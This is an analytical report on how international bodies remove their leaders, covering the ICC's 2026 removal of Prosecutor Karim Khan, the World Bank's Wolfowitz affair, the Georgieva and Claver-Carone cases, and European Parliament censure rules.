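| Deputy Prosecutor | The Prosecutor | 63 (absolute majority) |

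The 82 votes against Khan were 19 more than the treaty required. They would have been two too few to remove a judge.

The Assembly had never removed a Prosecutor before. Schabas knows of two earlier proceedings, one against the first Prosecutor and one against a judge he represented. Both were secret, and the one against the first Prosecutor became known only because a wrongfully dismissed employee took a case to the ILO's tribunal.

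### From the first report to the suspension

On 3 May 2024 a third party told the Independent Oversight Mechanism, the Court's internal watchdog, of allegations about Khan's conduct towards a woman on his staff. The watchdog answers to the Assembly, not the Prosecutor, which on paper gave it an independence from the head of the organization that most UN agencies' watchdogs lack. But when the woman declined to make a formal complaint, it closed the matter within days, according to Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor*, which defends the removal and Norway's vote for it.

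An oversight body that acts only on a formal complaint depends on a junior employee's willingness to accuse the most powerful person in the office. In a 2025 staff survey described by Just Security, most of those who had experienced harassment or abuse of authority said someone senior was responsible, and most had never reported it because they feared retaliation. None of those who reported it saw disciplinary action follow.

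The allegations became public on 24 October 2024. Khan denied them and four days later asked the watchdog to investigate. The watchdog did not object to an outside investigation instead, partly because of possible conflicts of interest. In November the Assembly's President, Päivi Kaukoranta of Finland, announced that she was seeking an outside investigation, and OIOS took it on. Khan kept working until May 2025, when he went on leave and his two deputies took over.

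*Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and five other groups, describes what followed. In June 2025 the Assembly's Bureau, its governing board of 21 states, created a panel of three outside judges to advise it on the investigators' report. The report arrived on 11 December 2025 and the judges' advice on 9 March 2026. In April the Bureau reportedly voted to continue the case, and in May both Khan and the woman reportedly made written submissions.

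On 8 June the Bureau suspended Khan on full pay and referred the case to the full Assembly. On 19 June the regulator of barristers in England and Wales also suspended him from practice. The Jewish Chronicle's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan loses appeal to lift suspension as barrister* (2026) reports that he lost his appeal against that second suspension in July.

### What the investigators and the judges concluded

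Neither report is public, so outsiders know their contents only through leaks and the parties. According to FIDH's summary, the Guardian reported that the investigators found evidence establishing a factual basis for the woman's account of non-consensual sexual contact at Khan's home, on official trips and at the Court. The New York Times reported that they also found evidence of retaliation against two employees who had passed on her allegations. The investigators had to establish facts, but Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, complained that the investigation did not make clear factual findings.

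The three judges had the narrower task of deciding whether the facts in the investigators' report amounted to misconduct under the Court's rules, and they heard no witnesses. They advised that the findings did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty. IADL's *The ASP's Vote to Remove ICC Chief Prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), a statement by a lawyers' association opposed to the removal, says they were unanimous. According to the German broadcaster DW, they considered the evidence insufficient to prove the allegations "beyond a reasonable doubt".

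The two conclusions are compatible, because evidence can support an accusation and still fall short of the standard that criminal courts use. Khan's lawyer went further than the judges when he said that the investigation had found no misconduct. The panel was only advisory, as defenders of the removal stress, but that does not explain why the Bureau disagreed with the only judges who had examined the file.

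The Bureau has not published its reasons. It may have applied a lower standard of proof, as employers often do, or taken a different view of the evidence. It may also have decided a different question. Reuters reported that the Bureau found Khan had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer (*International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan, insiders say*, South China Morning Post, 2026). Such a finding might not require proof that she had not consented. Khan denies any wrongdoing.

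### Governments as fact-finders

Schabas objects most to the Bureau's part in the case. Its members are governments, and their delegates vote as instructed, so he thinks it cannot assess evidence impartially. He also writes that the Assembly departed from the procedure in the Court's rules, but Just Security argues that no procedure existed for allegations of this kind.

FIDH replies that the rules allow the Bureau to disagree with a panel and recommend removal anyway. But it cites the rules as the Assembly amended them on 5 December 2025, six months after the Bureau created the panel and six days before the investigators' report arrived. States may have had good reasons to fix a poor procedure, but changing it during the only case it applied to made it hard to rebut the charge that they were improvising.

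*Before the Assembly*, a commentary written just before the vote, says that improvised procedures had harmed the complainant, Khan and the Court. But it also says that Khan should not return to his duties, and that in an ordinary institution he would probably have resigned long before.

Schabas proposes that an independent judicial body, perhaps a panel of former ICC judges, should establish the facts. The states could vote on removal only if that body found serious misconduct. If the 2026 panel's advice had been binding in this way, the states could not have voted on removal. But that panel heard no witnesses, and a body that questioned both Khan and the woman might have reached a different conclusion. The proposal would protect a Prosecutor from hostile governments, but it would also let a few judges prevent a removal that most states want.

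He also suggests making decisions depend less on one person. The Assembly could elect more Deputy Prosecutors and let the whole group decide by majority whether to open investigations and whose arrest to seek. Two-thirds of the Assembly would have to approve a change to the Court's rules, but the treaty would not need amending. A compromised Prosecutor would then do less damage, and a government would gain less by threatening or removing the Prosecutor.

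The complainant also had reasons to criticize the procedure. The ILO's tribunal treats a harassment claim and a disciplinary case as separate matters, and an organization has to decide both. In June 2026 FIDH found no public sign that anyone at the Court had ruled on the complainant's claim, as distinct from the disciplinary case against Khan.

### The vote of 24 July 2026

The Assembly met at UN headquarters in New York. Eleven states had lost their votes because of unpaid dues, according to the United Nations' *ICC* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening meeting. Two of them paid in time, and the Assembly waived the suspension for all the others that asked. Removal needed 63 votes however many states took part, so the waivers could only help the side that wanted Khan out. The margin was much larger than the number of waivers, so they did not decide the result.

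The states then debated in private. The Associated Press article *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a motion that would have made removal harder failed in the morning, and that the states voted on removal several hours ahead of schedule. Just Security reports 82 votes in favour, 13 against and 15 abstentions, so 15 states did not vote. Kaukoranta announced that the Assembly had found that Khan "committed serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty" and had removed him.

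Khan's lawyer, Tayab Ali, said that the Assembly had excluded Khan from the session and had not allowed him to make submissions, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). The United Nations' *ICC*, a transcript of the closing meeting, records Kaukoranta as saying that delegates had considered Khan's earlier submissions to the panel and the Bureau. The dispute therefore seems to be about whether Khan could address the voting states. Article 46 gives an accused official a full opportunity to present evidence and make submissions, but otherwise bars him from taking part in the consideration of the matter. That supports keeping Khan out of the debate, but gives less support to denying him a hearing beforehand, if that is what happened.

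Khan's lawyers also argue that the ambassadors voted only on whether to remove him, never on whether he was guilty. Kaukoranta announced both a finding and a removal. But under the rules that FIDH describes, a vote against removal would have sent the case back to the Bureau to choose a lesser penalty. So a state that thought Khan had done nothing wrong could not have cleared him by voting no.

### Was the case political?

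In May 2024 Khan applied for warrants to arrest Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister; Yoav Gallant, then its defence minister; and leaders of Hamas. The judges issued warrants for the two Israelis that November. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025 and later on other Court officials. A week before the vote on his removal, the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced a "sweeping campaign" to dismantle the threat he said the Court posed to American sovereignty. Khan's lawyers called the allegations part of an orchestrated campaign against him over the warrants.

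This claim has two parts, that someone invented or promoted the complaint for political reasons and that governments voted for political reasons. There is little public evidence for the first. The report to the watchdog came 17 days before Khan announced that he was seeking the warrants, so it was not a reaction to the announcement, though his office had been investigating the situation since 2021. FIDH cites press reports that private intelligence firms in London spent months searching for links between the woman or her family and Israel, and found none. Fox News quotes a witness in the judges' report who said that a colleague raised the idea of Israeli intelligence involvement when staff confronted Khan in May 2024, and that Khan seized on it as a "lifeline".

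The suspicion had some basis, since journalists have documented threats by Israeli agents against Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda. But foreign pressure on a Prosecutor does not show that an employee's account is false.

The claim about the governments' motives is stronger. Schabas thinks anger over the Netanyahu warrant was "surely" a factor for some states on the Bureau, though he adds that others were simply unimpressed by Khan's explanations. In *ICC* (2026), a JusticeInfo.net article, law professor Sergey Vasiliev refers to Israeli efforts to persuade member states to remove Khan. In the same article, Ezequiel Jimenez Martinez, an expert on the Court's governance, says more cautiously that Israel apparently campaigned in the last few weeks before the vote, and he wants to know whether any states departed from the rules.

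Just Security replies that no two regional groups could have supplied even the 63 votes needed for removal, because the two largest, Africa and Latin America with the Caribbean, have only 61 of the 125 states between them. This shows how broad the majority was, but not why each state joined it. Politics changed the outcome only if at least 20 of the 82 states that voted for removal would not have done so on the evidence alone. That seems like a lot, though nobody can check how many there were. Political motives may also have influenced the other side, since a government that wanted to protect the warrants, or to avoid seeming to give in to Washington, had a reason to keep Khan whatever he had done.

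The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands, Ammar Hijazi, said the decision "was not a political proxy vote" on any of the Court's cases. His statement carries some weight because his government had more to lose than most if the removal weakened the case against Israel's leaders. FIDH welcomed the decision in *International Criminal Court Prosecutor's removal* (2026) and condemned the attacks on the Court, treating the two as separate issues.

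The removal did not cancel the warrants, which only the judges can withdraw. Khan's deputies had been running the Palestine investigation since May 2025. If any government voted to remove him to appease Washington, it gained little. In September 2026 Laucci listed the Court's President, nine judges, both Deputy Prosecutors and Khan among those under American or Russian sanctions.

### A long vacancy and a possible lawsuit

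Venezuela announced its withdrawal from the Court within hours of the vote, citing geographical bias. The Jerusalem Post's *ICC faces search for new prosecutor after Karim Khan dismissal* puts the number of withdrawing states at five. In September, American sanctions on Court officials and visa restrictions on some delegations led the Bureau to move the Assembly's annual session from New York to The Hague, where it was due to sit from 30 November to 7 December. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) announced the move.

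States will not elect a new Prosecutor until December 2027, under the timetable in the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election* (2026). Applications close on 31 January 2027. The Court's watchdog will then check every qualified applicant's background and open a confidential channel for allegations against them. During the election that chose Khan, civil society groups complained that background checks were not stringent enough.

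EJIL: Talk!'s *Electing the Fourth ICC Prosecutor* (2026), by Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev, welcomes the new vetting but points out that there are still no rules for the private bargaining among states that decided all three earlier elections. Khan was not on the expert committee's shortlist of four in 2020. The Bureau added him and four others afterwards, and he won the secret ballot in February 2021. Another candidate added late could win, but would presumably be vetted too.

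By then the office will have had no elected head for at least 17 months, and deputies will have run it for more than two and a half years. A state that dislikes an investigation could benefit from that delay even if the removal was fair. Roth argued for choosing a successor quickly, perhaps one of the deputies. But the JusticeInfo.net article *ICC* points out that the deputies may face questions about what they knew of the allegations and how they protected their staff.

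Khan's lawyer said after the vote that he would challenge the decision by every available legal means. The Assembly has no appeal body, so the main route is the ILO's tribunal in Geneva, which heard Bustani's case. The tribunal allows 90 days to file a complaint against a final decision. That period ended on 22 October 2026, counting from the vote. No filing had been reported by early December, but such complaints often become public only when the tribunal issues its judgment.

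Khan would have a harder case than Bustani in some respects, because the Rome Statute has a removal clause, the Assembly relied on specific allegations, and outside investigators had examined them. His best argument would be that the only judges to examine the findings advised that the findings did not establish misconduct, and that governments then overruled the judges without publishing reasons. The tribunal has generally required proof beyond reasonable doubt before an organization punishes an employee for misconduct, and the three judges reportedly applied the same standard. While the case was still before the Bureau, Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, advised member states that an appeal by Khan would have a considerable chance of success, according to an article reposted by the Lemkin Institute.

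The tribunal can order an organization to take an employee back, but Jimenez Martinez notes that it has done so only in ordinary staff disputes, not over a political decision of this kind. He expects a case to take many months, if not years. If the judgment came after December 2027, the states would already have elected a fourth Prosecutor, and the tribunal would have to decide whether to reinstate the dismissed one anyway. It did not face that question in Bustani's case because he asked only for money.

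## Development banks and the IMF: removal by shareholder vote

The World Bank's directors can dismiss its President without a finding of misconduct, which the ICC's members needed before they could remove Karim Khan. The countries the directors represent vote roughly in proportion to the shares they own. The directors have never used this power. They came closest in May 2007, when they probably had the votes to dismiss Paul Wolfowitz but negotiated his resignation instead.

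### How the votes work

The World Bank's main lending arm is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, whose founding treaty governs the presidency. Each member has one vote per share, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. According to the World Bank, each country had 250 basic votes until 2012, when an amendment set the total for all members at 5.55 per cent of all votes.

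The basic votes hardly mattered in 2007, because those of all 185 members together made up less than 3 per cent of the total. *G20 International Financial Institutions Governance* (Guebert 2008) gives the United States 265,219 of the 1,619,599 votes in mid-2008, or 16.38 per cent, and Japan 7.86 per cent.

On the Bank's board, 24 Executive Directors cast these votes for the members. In 2007 the five largest shareholders (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) each appointed a director. The remaining 180 countries elected the other 19, most of whom represented a group of countries. A director has to cast all the group's votes the same way. Ireland was in Canada's group, for example, so the group's director cast Ireland's votes with the rest, even if the Irish government disagreed.

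Article V, section 5 of the treaty lets the directors dismiss the President by a majority of the votes cast, since it sets no special majority. This wasn't clear to everyone at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Wolfowitz faulted for ‘damage done’ to the World Bank* noted that some decisions need 85 per cent, and that the United States would have a veto if dismissal was one of them. The United States can block a treaty amendment alone, because amendments do need 85 per cent, but it has no veto over a dismissal.

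### Who could have outvoted the United States

The directors never voted on removing Wolfowitz, but two sources allow a rough count of how they might have voted. Bhattacharya's *Voice and Vote Reform in the World Bank* (2008) lists the votes each of the 24 directors held in September 2008, when the American share was still 16.4 per cent, as it had been in May 2007. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank, reports in its newsletter *From Wolfowitz to Zoellick* (2007) that European, Asian and Latin American directors wanted Wolfowitz to resign, and that the United States, Japan, Canada and the African directors were defending him.

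| Directors, by lead country | Reported position | Share of votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Resign | 32.2 |
| Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | Resign | 10.4 |
| China, India, Malaysia | Resign | 8.7 |
| United States | Stay | 16.4 |
| Japan, Canada and the two African directors | Stay | 17.1 |
| Australia, Kuwait, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia | Unclear | 15.1 |

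The directors who reportedly wanted him out held 51.3 per cent of the vote, enough to dismiss him even if everyone else had voted against. The Europeans alone would have lost, with 32.2 per cent for dismissal and 33.5 per cent against, even if all the other directors had abstained. With the Latin Americans, they would have had 42.6 per cent and would have won unless enough of the remaining directors voted no.

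If every director voted, the United States needed allies with about another 34 per cent of the votes to defeat a motion. Japan, Canada and the African directors had half of that, and the support of all five uncommitted directors would have brought the American side only to 48.6 per cent. Wolfowitz's defenders also could not have stopped the meeting by staying away, because a quorum is a majority of the directors holding at least half the votes, and the other nineteen directors held about two-thirds.

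The majority was narrow, though, and without Malaysia's group the coalition would have had less than half the votes and needed some abstentions. The Bretton Woods Project also named regions rather than individual directors. A government that wants a President to resign may still hesitate to vote for his dismissal.

The President chairs the board and, under the treaty, casts the deciding vote in a tie. Wolfowitz would presumably have had to give up that vote, because his contract bound him to a code of conduct that requires officials to withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict of interest.

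### Shaha Riza's secondment

Wolfowitz was the second-ranking official at the US Defense Department and one of the main architects of the Iraq war when President George W. Bush chose him for the Bank. His partner, Shaha Riza, had worked at the Bank since 1997 and was a communications officer for the Middle East and North Africa. The Bank's staff rules treat a sexual relationship between a staff member and a direct or indirect supervisor as a conflict of interest, and the Bank's president supervises almost everyone there, directly or indirectly.

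He disclosed the relationship in May 2005, before signing his contract, and offered to take no part in personnel decisions about her. His lawyer insisted that the two could still have professional contact.

The matter went to the board's Ethics Committee, a small group of directors chaired by Ad Melkert of the Netherlands. The World Bank's *Record of Ethics Committee Deliberations on Case No. 2* shows that the committee took it seriously. The head of human resources told its members that 581 couples worked at the Bank. The ethics officer said that nobody had treated recusal as adequate in earlier cases, and that staff were watching to see whether some people got special treatment.

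The committee decided unanimously that recusal was not enough. On 27 July Melkert sent Wolfowitz its informal advice to move Riza to a position outside his supervision and promote her to make up for the disruption to her career. The advice did not mention a salary. On 8 August Melkert added that the committee could not deal with a staff member directly, so Wolfowitz should ask the head of human resources, Xavier Coll, to meet her and report back. In effect, the committee left Wolfowitz, despite his conflict of interest, to instruct the official who would negotiate with his partner.

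Wolfowitz gave Coll written terms on 11 August under which Riza would work at the US State Department while the Bank kept paying her. Her salary rose from about $133,000 to $180,000 and later reached $193,590, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Wolfowitz broke World Bank rules, says panel* (2007). The money was tax-free. An ordinary promotion would have raised her salary by $5,000 to $20,000, according to passages of the later inquiry's report in The Nation's *The Wolfowitz Report*. The agreement also gave her automatic promotions and annual raises at more than twice the usual rate.

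Riza had proposed the terms herself. She told the inquiry that she chose $180,000 because two successive vice-presidents had refused to promote her, which she attributed to discrimination against a Muslim Arab woman who questioned the status quo.

Wolfowitz then told Melkert in a memo that Riza had agreed to work outside the Bank and that he considered the matter closed. The memo did not mention her pay. In October Melkert replied that the outcome was consistent with the committee's advice.

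Three months later, in January 2006, someone using the name John Smith e-mailed the Bank's investigators and all 24 directors, alleging that Riza's salary had risen from about $130,000 to $180,000 and that two of Wolfowitz's aides had excessive contracts. The investigators reported to the President and could not investigate him, so the complaint went to the Ethics Committee, which had a second chance to examine the case. In February the committee concluded that the allegations about Riza were consistent with its earlier resolution of the case and needed no further review. It was in effect judging a complaint about its own advice. The directors had the salary figures more than a year before the scandal broke.

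### The staff revolt

In early April 2007 the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, published Riza's payroll data. The story was especially damaging because Wolfowitz had made fighting corruption the main theme of his presidency and had pressed borrowing countries to reduce it in their governments.

The Staff Association called a gathering at headquarters, and Wolfowitz came uninvited to defend himself. The association demanded his resignation within an hour of his public apology for a "mistake". Inter Press Service quotes the association as saying that his conduct had "destroyed the staff's trust in his leadership".

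Over the following weeks, 37 of the Bank's 39 country directors, 42 of its most senior former executives and a serving managing director, Graeme Wheeler, joined the calls for him to go. The Bank's evaluation department complained that staff were losing their ability to work with clients. The Bretton Woods Project reported that work at headquarters almost stopped.

Some outsiders wanted him to leave regardless of what the inquiry found. The Center for Global Development's *Time For A Change At The World Bank* (2007), written on 13 April, argued that he had become a distraction and could no longer lead by influence. Two days later, the ministers who oversee the Bank called the situation "of great concern to all of us" and asked the directors to complete their investigation.

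Staff had no vote on the presidency, but the Bank cannot lend without them, and their revolt made it harder for any government to claim that the President could carry on.

### The inquiry and Wolfowitz's defence

On 6 April the directors set up an ad hoc group of seven directors to gather the facts. After the group's short first report, they widened its mandate to cover the rules, Wolfowitz's contract and any conflict of interest. The group interviewed current and former officials with a stenographer present and let Wolfowitz respond to a draft report.

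Its final report, published on 14 May, found that he had broken his contract, the code of conduct and several staff rules. He had set the terms of his partner's package when he should have withdrawn from the matter, and the raise was larger than the rules allowed. Coll testified that Wolfowitz's office had told him to stop consulting the Bank's General Counsel, and that he had warned Wolfowitz that the terms were outside the rules. Wolfowitz said he knew Coll was uncomfortable but did not know that any rule was being broken. The group concluded that Wolfowitz considered himself an outsider to whom the Bank's rules did not apply.

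The group did not recommend dismissal. It asked the directors to consider whether Wolfowitz could still provide the leadership the Bank needed.

Wolfowitz's main defence was that he had followed the Ethics Committee's advice as he understood it. The committee's records partly support this. The committee had recommended a promotion, told him to instruct Coll, and later closed the case twice, the second time after the e-mail about Riza's pay. The ad hoc group conceded that the committee's advice "was not a model of clarity".

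Wolfowitz also argued that the arrangement settled a possible legal claim. American Thinker's *World Bank Wolfowitz Report with Wolfowitz's Response* (2007), which reprints the draft report with his amendments, includes his complaint that the group had refused to consider whether the package was a reasonable settlement for an employee forced out of her job. This is his strongest argument about the pay, because the General Counsel had told the committee in 2005 that the Bank could offer an ad hoc raise to settle claims. But the General Counsel's office is the kind of office that decides whether an employee like Riza has a claim and what it is worth, and Coll said he had been told to keep the lawyers out.

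Wolfowitz added that the Bank had tolerated a similar conflict before. Its former managing director, Shengman Zhang, had indirectly supervised his own wife, and nobody had required her to move. Inter Press Service notes that Zhang was among the former officials who now wanted Wolfowitz to resign. Melkert had answered Wolfowitz's argument in June 2005, writing to him that "what has not been right could not be an example to follow".

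Wolfowitz's claim that he had tried to stay out of decisions about Riza was weaker. The Government Accountability Project drew attention to statements by Melkert and Roberto Dañino, the General Counsel in 2005, that Wolfowitz had insisted on keeping professional contact with her. The lawyer's e-mail in capitals supports their statements. In his amendments to the draft, Wolfowitz replied that the rules barred only "routine" professional contact. That does not explain why he set his partner's salary after offering to withdraw from all personnel decisions about her.

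Overall, the evidence justified the finding of a conflict of interest. It was less clear that the evidence justified dismissal, because the committee had seen the salary figure and had not objected.

### Washington and the Europeans

The Bush administration defended Wolfowitz almost to the end. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on the day of the report that he hoped Wolfowitz would be able to continue. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called his counterparts in the other large economies to say that the facts did not justify dismissing him. The White House asked for a few hours' delay before the report went to the board.

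Germany, France and the Netherlands led the push for him to resign. African governments were in a difficult position, because he had supported debt relief for some of them and because, according to the Bretton Woods Project, they faced veiled American threats. African campaign groups objected to the suggestion that Africa backed him.

The directors considered dismissing him, asking him to resign, declaring a lack of confidence in him or reprimanding him. By mid-May they were leaning towards a statement harsh enough to make it impossible for him to stay, which would have spared them a vote on dismissal.

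### The bargain of 17 May

Wolfowitz appeared before the board on 15 May. His lawyer, Robert Bennett, said the next day that Wolfowitz "would rather be voted out" than resign under a cloud. Gjelten and Norris reported in *Wolfowitz Resigns; Officially Leaves Post in June* that two days of negotiation followed, mostly about how to word the announcement.

In a statement published on 17 May (World Bank 2007), the directors said that Wolfowitz had assured them he acted ethically and in good faith, "and we accept that". They also accepted that the others involved had acted ethically and in good faith. They said that "a number of individuals" had made "a number of mistakes" and that the Bank's systems had failed under the strain. They thanked Wolfowitz for his work and announced that he would leave on 30 June.

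Wolfowitz (2007), in *Statement From Paul Wolfowitz*, said he was pleased that the directors had accepted his assurance after reviewing all the evidence. He presented the resignation as his own conclusion about what was best for the Bank. His statement was almost five times as long as the directors' and mostly listed what the Bank had achieved under him.

The directors neither withdrew nor endorsed the ad hoc group's report, as Frontline's *Forced exit* (2007) pointed out. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the report. A person can break rules in good faith, but the group had also accused Wolfowitz of putting his own interests ahead of the Bank's.

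The Bretton Woods Project mentions speculation, neither confirmed nor denied, that the late date let him collect a bonus due in June for two years' service.

### Why the directors did not vote

The World Bank's directors had little legal reason to bargain, because the Bank's treaty has a rule for dismissing its president. The OPCW had no such rule when it dismissed José Bustani, and it had to pay him damages.

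The main obstacle to a vote was the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder. A vote would have set it against its closest allies, and in the words of NPR's *Wolfowitz Agrees to Resign World Bank in June* (2007), "No one wanted that." Britain and France were changing leaders, and Germany was about to host a summit of the large economies. The Bank was also raising money that year for its fund for the poorest members. The ad hoc group feared that the scandal would deter donors, and an open fight with Washington was unlikely to help.

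This gave Wolfowitz some bargaining power even though he was likely to lose. By refusing to resign, he could force the directors to hold a vote they badly wanted to avoid. In return for resigning, he wanted a sentence about his good faith, which governments could grant without giving anything up.

The directors may also have acted out of self-interest. Bennett had threatened to make board and staff salaries public, and a contested dismissal would have drawn attention to the Ethics Committee's decision of February 2006. A statement that spread the blame among unnamed individuals suited the directors as well as Wolfowitz.

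The directors' power to dismiss Wolfowitz still mattered. He had wanted to stay, and the administration stopped backing him only after the report, when he could no longer count on surviving a vote. The directors secured his resignation three days after the report appeared, with three years of his term left. The ICC, which had to prove misconduct and follow a procedure, took more than two years to remove its Prosecutor.

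### The Staff Association's objection

The Staff Association welcomed Wolfowitz's resignation but called the terms "not acceptable" and said they completely undermined the principles of good governance, according to The Washington Times (2007). It wanted the board to put him on leave at once, appoint an acting President and bar him from any decision about the Bank's work or its staff. One reason was fear of retaliation, since hundreds of employees had demonstrated or signed petitions against him and he would remain their superior for six weeks.

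Wolfowitz offered to hand policy and personnel decisions to the managing directors. This did not satisfy the association's head, Alison Cave, who said staff felt "in a state of limbo" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Interim manager is urged for bank*, 2007). The offer was informal and gave little protection. The Bretton Woods Project reports that before he left, Wolfowitz named a former US Defense Department consultant as the Bank's director for Iraq, although the interview panel doubted the man's analytical background and knowledge of the Bank.

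Cave also accused the Bank of hypocrisy, asking how its employees could tell governments what to do when the Bank said one thing and did another. The Bank lectured borrowers on corruption, yet its directors had just thanked a President who their own colleagues had found had broken the rules.

Her criticism of the wording is persuasive. The directors could have accepted the resignation without giving an opinion on his good faith, though he might then have refused to sign. The six-week delay is harder to defend, because appointing an acting President would have harmed the governments much less than a public vote.

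### The American custom

Since the Bank opened in 1946, the United States has in practice chosen its President and European governments have chosen the head of the IMF, although no treaty requires this. Each side usually supports the other's candidate. On the 2008 figures, European support would give an American candidate at the Bank almost half the votes without any from other regions.

Critics thought this arrangement was the real fault. Project Syndicate's *Wolfowitz and the World Bank at Bay* argued that Wolfowitz's resignation would not restore the Bank's credibility unless the selection process also changed. In *Wolfowitz Is at the Door* (Mekay 2007), Bruce Jenkins of the Bank Information Center, a watchdog group, asked how a senior Pentagon official had come to lead a development institution and why the board had failed to oversee him.

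The custom probably made it harder to remove Wolfowitz, because the directors would have been overruling the American president, who had in effect chosen him. It may also explain some of his difficulties with the staff and the board, since he had never had to win their support in a contest. Eckhard Deutscher, the German director, said the day after the resignation that the underlying causes were Wolfowitz's management style, his failure to consult the board and his lack of a vision for the Bank.

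But the custom also made the bargain possible, because Washington could give up Wolfowitz and still choose his successor. MarketWatch's *Wolfowitz Resigns From World Bank* (2007) reports that American officials were negotiating with European directors to keep the right to name the President in exchange for the resignation. If the next President had been likely to come from another country, the administration would have had a stronger reason to defend Wolfowitz.

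European governments had their own reason to keep the custom that an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF. In late June 2007 the IMF's Spanish head, Rodrigo de Rato, announced that he would leave early, and by November a Frenchman, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had replaced him. At the Bank, Bush nominated Robert Zoellick, a former US trade representative, who took over on 1 July. The custom has lasted, and when the United States nominated Ajay Banga to lead the Bank in 2023, no other country put forward a candidate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

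### Georgieva and Claver-Carone

Two later cases show how the same kind of rule works when the largest shareholder takes a different position.

In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the World Bank's board, reported on irregularities in *Doing Business*, the Bank's annual ranking of how easy countries make it to run a company. It found that in 2017 Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had put undue pressure on staff to improve China's position. China ranked 85th in a draft and 78th in the published report. The Bank was then seeking more capital from its members, including China. By 2021 Georgieva was Managing Director of the IMF, so the IMF's board had to decide whether she would stay.

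She rejected the findings. Her lawyer said the firm had told her she was a witness and not a subject of the inquiry. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the ranking and reported to her, said she had never pressured him to change data.

The IMF's directors questioned both the law firm and Georgieva. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom supported her, while the United States and Japan reportedly had more doubts. On 11 October the board announced that the information "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her. Janet Yellen, the US Treasury Secretary, told Georgieva that there was no basis for a change of leadership without further direct evidence. In 2024 the board gave her a second term.

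The IMF's rule would have let the directors dismiss her on mere suspicion, but they chose a standard of proof more like the one in a misconduct case. This was fair to her and also convenient for governments that wanted to keep her.

Mauricio Claver-Carone had no such support. He was a White House adviser when the Trump administration nominated him to lead the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends in Latin America and the Caribbean. His election in 2020 broke the bank's custom of choosing a President from Latin America, and several governments in the region resented it.

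In 2022 an anonymous complaint accused him of a relationship with a senior subordinate. The board hired the law firm Davis Polk, which found evidence of the relationship and reported that he had raised her pay by more than 40 per cent. Both denied the relationship, and he complained that the bank had not let him see or answer the final report.

On 22 September the fourteen executive directors voted unanimously to recommend his dismissal. The IDB's governors, who represent every member country, make the final decision. Dismissal requires a majority of the total voting power, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The governors dismissed him on 26 September with the support of the United States, which has about 30 per cent of the votes. The US Treasury said he had refused to cooperate fully with the investigation and had created a climate of fear.

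| | Wolfowitz, World Bank, 2007 | Georgieva, IMF, 2021 | Claver-Carone, IDB, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Directors, majority of weighted votes cast | Directors, majority of weighted votes cast | Governors, majority of total voting power |
| Inquiry | Seven of the Bank's own directors | Law firm hired by the World Bank, then review by the IMF's directors | Law firm hired by the IDB's board |
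| Largest shareholders | United States against dismissal, leading Europeans for resignation | United States doubtful, then accepted that she stay; leading Europeans for her | United States for dismissal |
| Result | Resigned on agreed terms | Stayed | Dismissed |

The other members had enough votes to outvote the United States in all three cases but never did so. Three cases cannot prove that dismissal requires American consent, especially as the evidence against Georgieva was the most disputed. But Wolfowitz and Claver-Carone were accused of similar misconduct, involving pay for a partner or alleged partner, and only Claver-Carone faced a vote. The administration that nominated him had left office in January 2021, whereas the one that nominated Wolfowitz was still in the White House and could negotiate for him.

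## The European Commission: removal by an elected parliament

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposes EU laws and enforces existing ones. It has a President and 26 other members, each from a different member state. The public elects the 720 members (MEPs) of the European Parliament, who can force out all 27 commissioners before their five-year term ends. It is unusual for elected politicians to have this power; at the World Bank, only governments' representatives can vote to dismiss the President.

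Parliament's power to remove the Commission predates its direct elections. In 1951 the treaty founding the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, gave an assembly of national parliamentarians the power to remove the executive, but only when it presented its annual report. Governments later extended the power to cover anything the Commission does, at any time. The European University Institute's history *The Fall of the Santer Commission (part 1)* points out that they never gave the same right to the Council or the European Council, where they themselves sit. But national leaders still nominate the next Commission President, whom Parliament can accept or reject.

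### How censure works

Under Article 234 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Parliament can dismiss the Commission by passing a motion of censure. MEPs must wait at least three days after the motion is tabled and then vote openly. The motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all MEPs. The commissioners must then "resign as a body" but continue to handle current business until their successors arrive, according to EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016). The successors serve only the rest of the term.

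Under Parliament's own rules, one-tenth of MEPs, currently 72, can table a motion of censure (Del Monte, 2024, *The European Parliament's powers*). If Parliament has voted on another such motion in the previous two months, tabling a new one takes one-fifth, or 144. The motion has to state its reasons, but they need not include misconduct.

A motion needs 480 votes if all 720 members vote, and 400 if 600 vote. If about 540 or fewer vote, two-thirds of the votes cast is no longer a majority of all MEPs, so the motion still needs 361.

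*The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study of voting in Parliament by the Swedish institute SIEPS, lists each group's seats in July 2026. The Commission usually relies on the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) with 184, the Socialists and Democrats with 135 and the liberal Renew Europe with 78. The remaining members, from the far left to the far right, have at most 323 votes, so even if they all voted together they would be 38 short of the minimum needed to remove a Commission. But the EPP could not save a Commission alone, because the other members have up to 536 votes.

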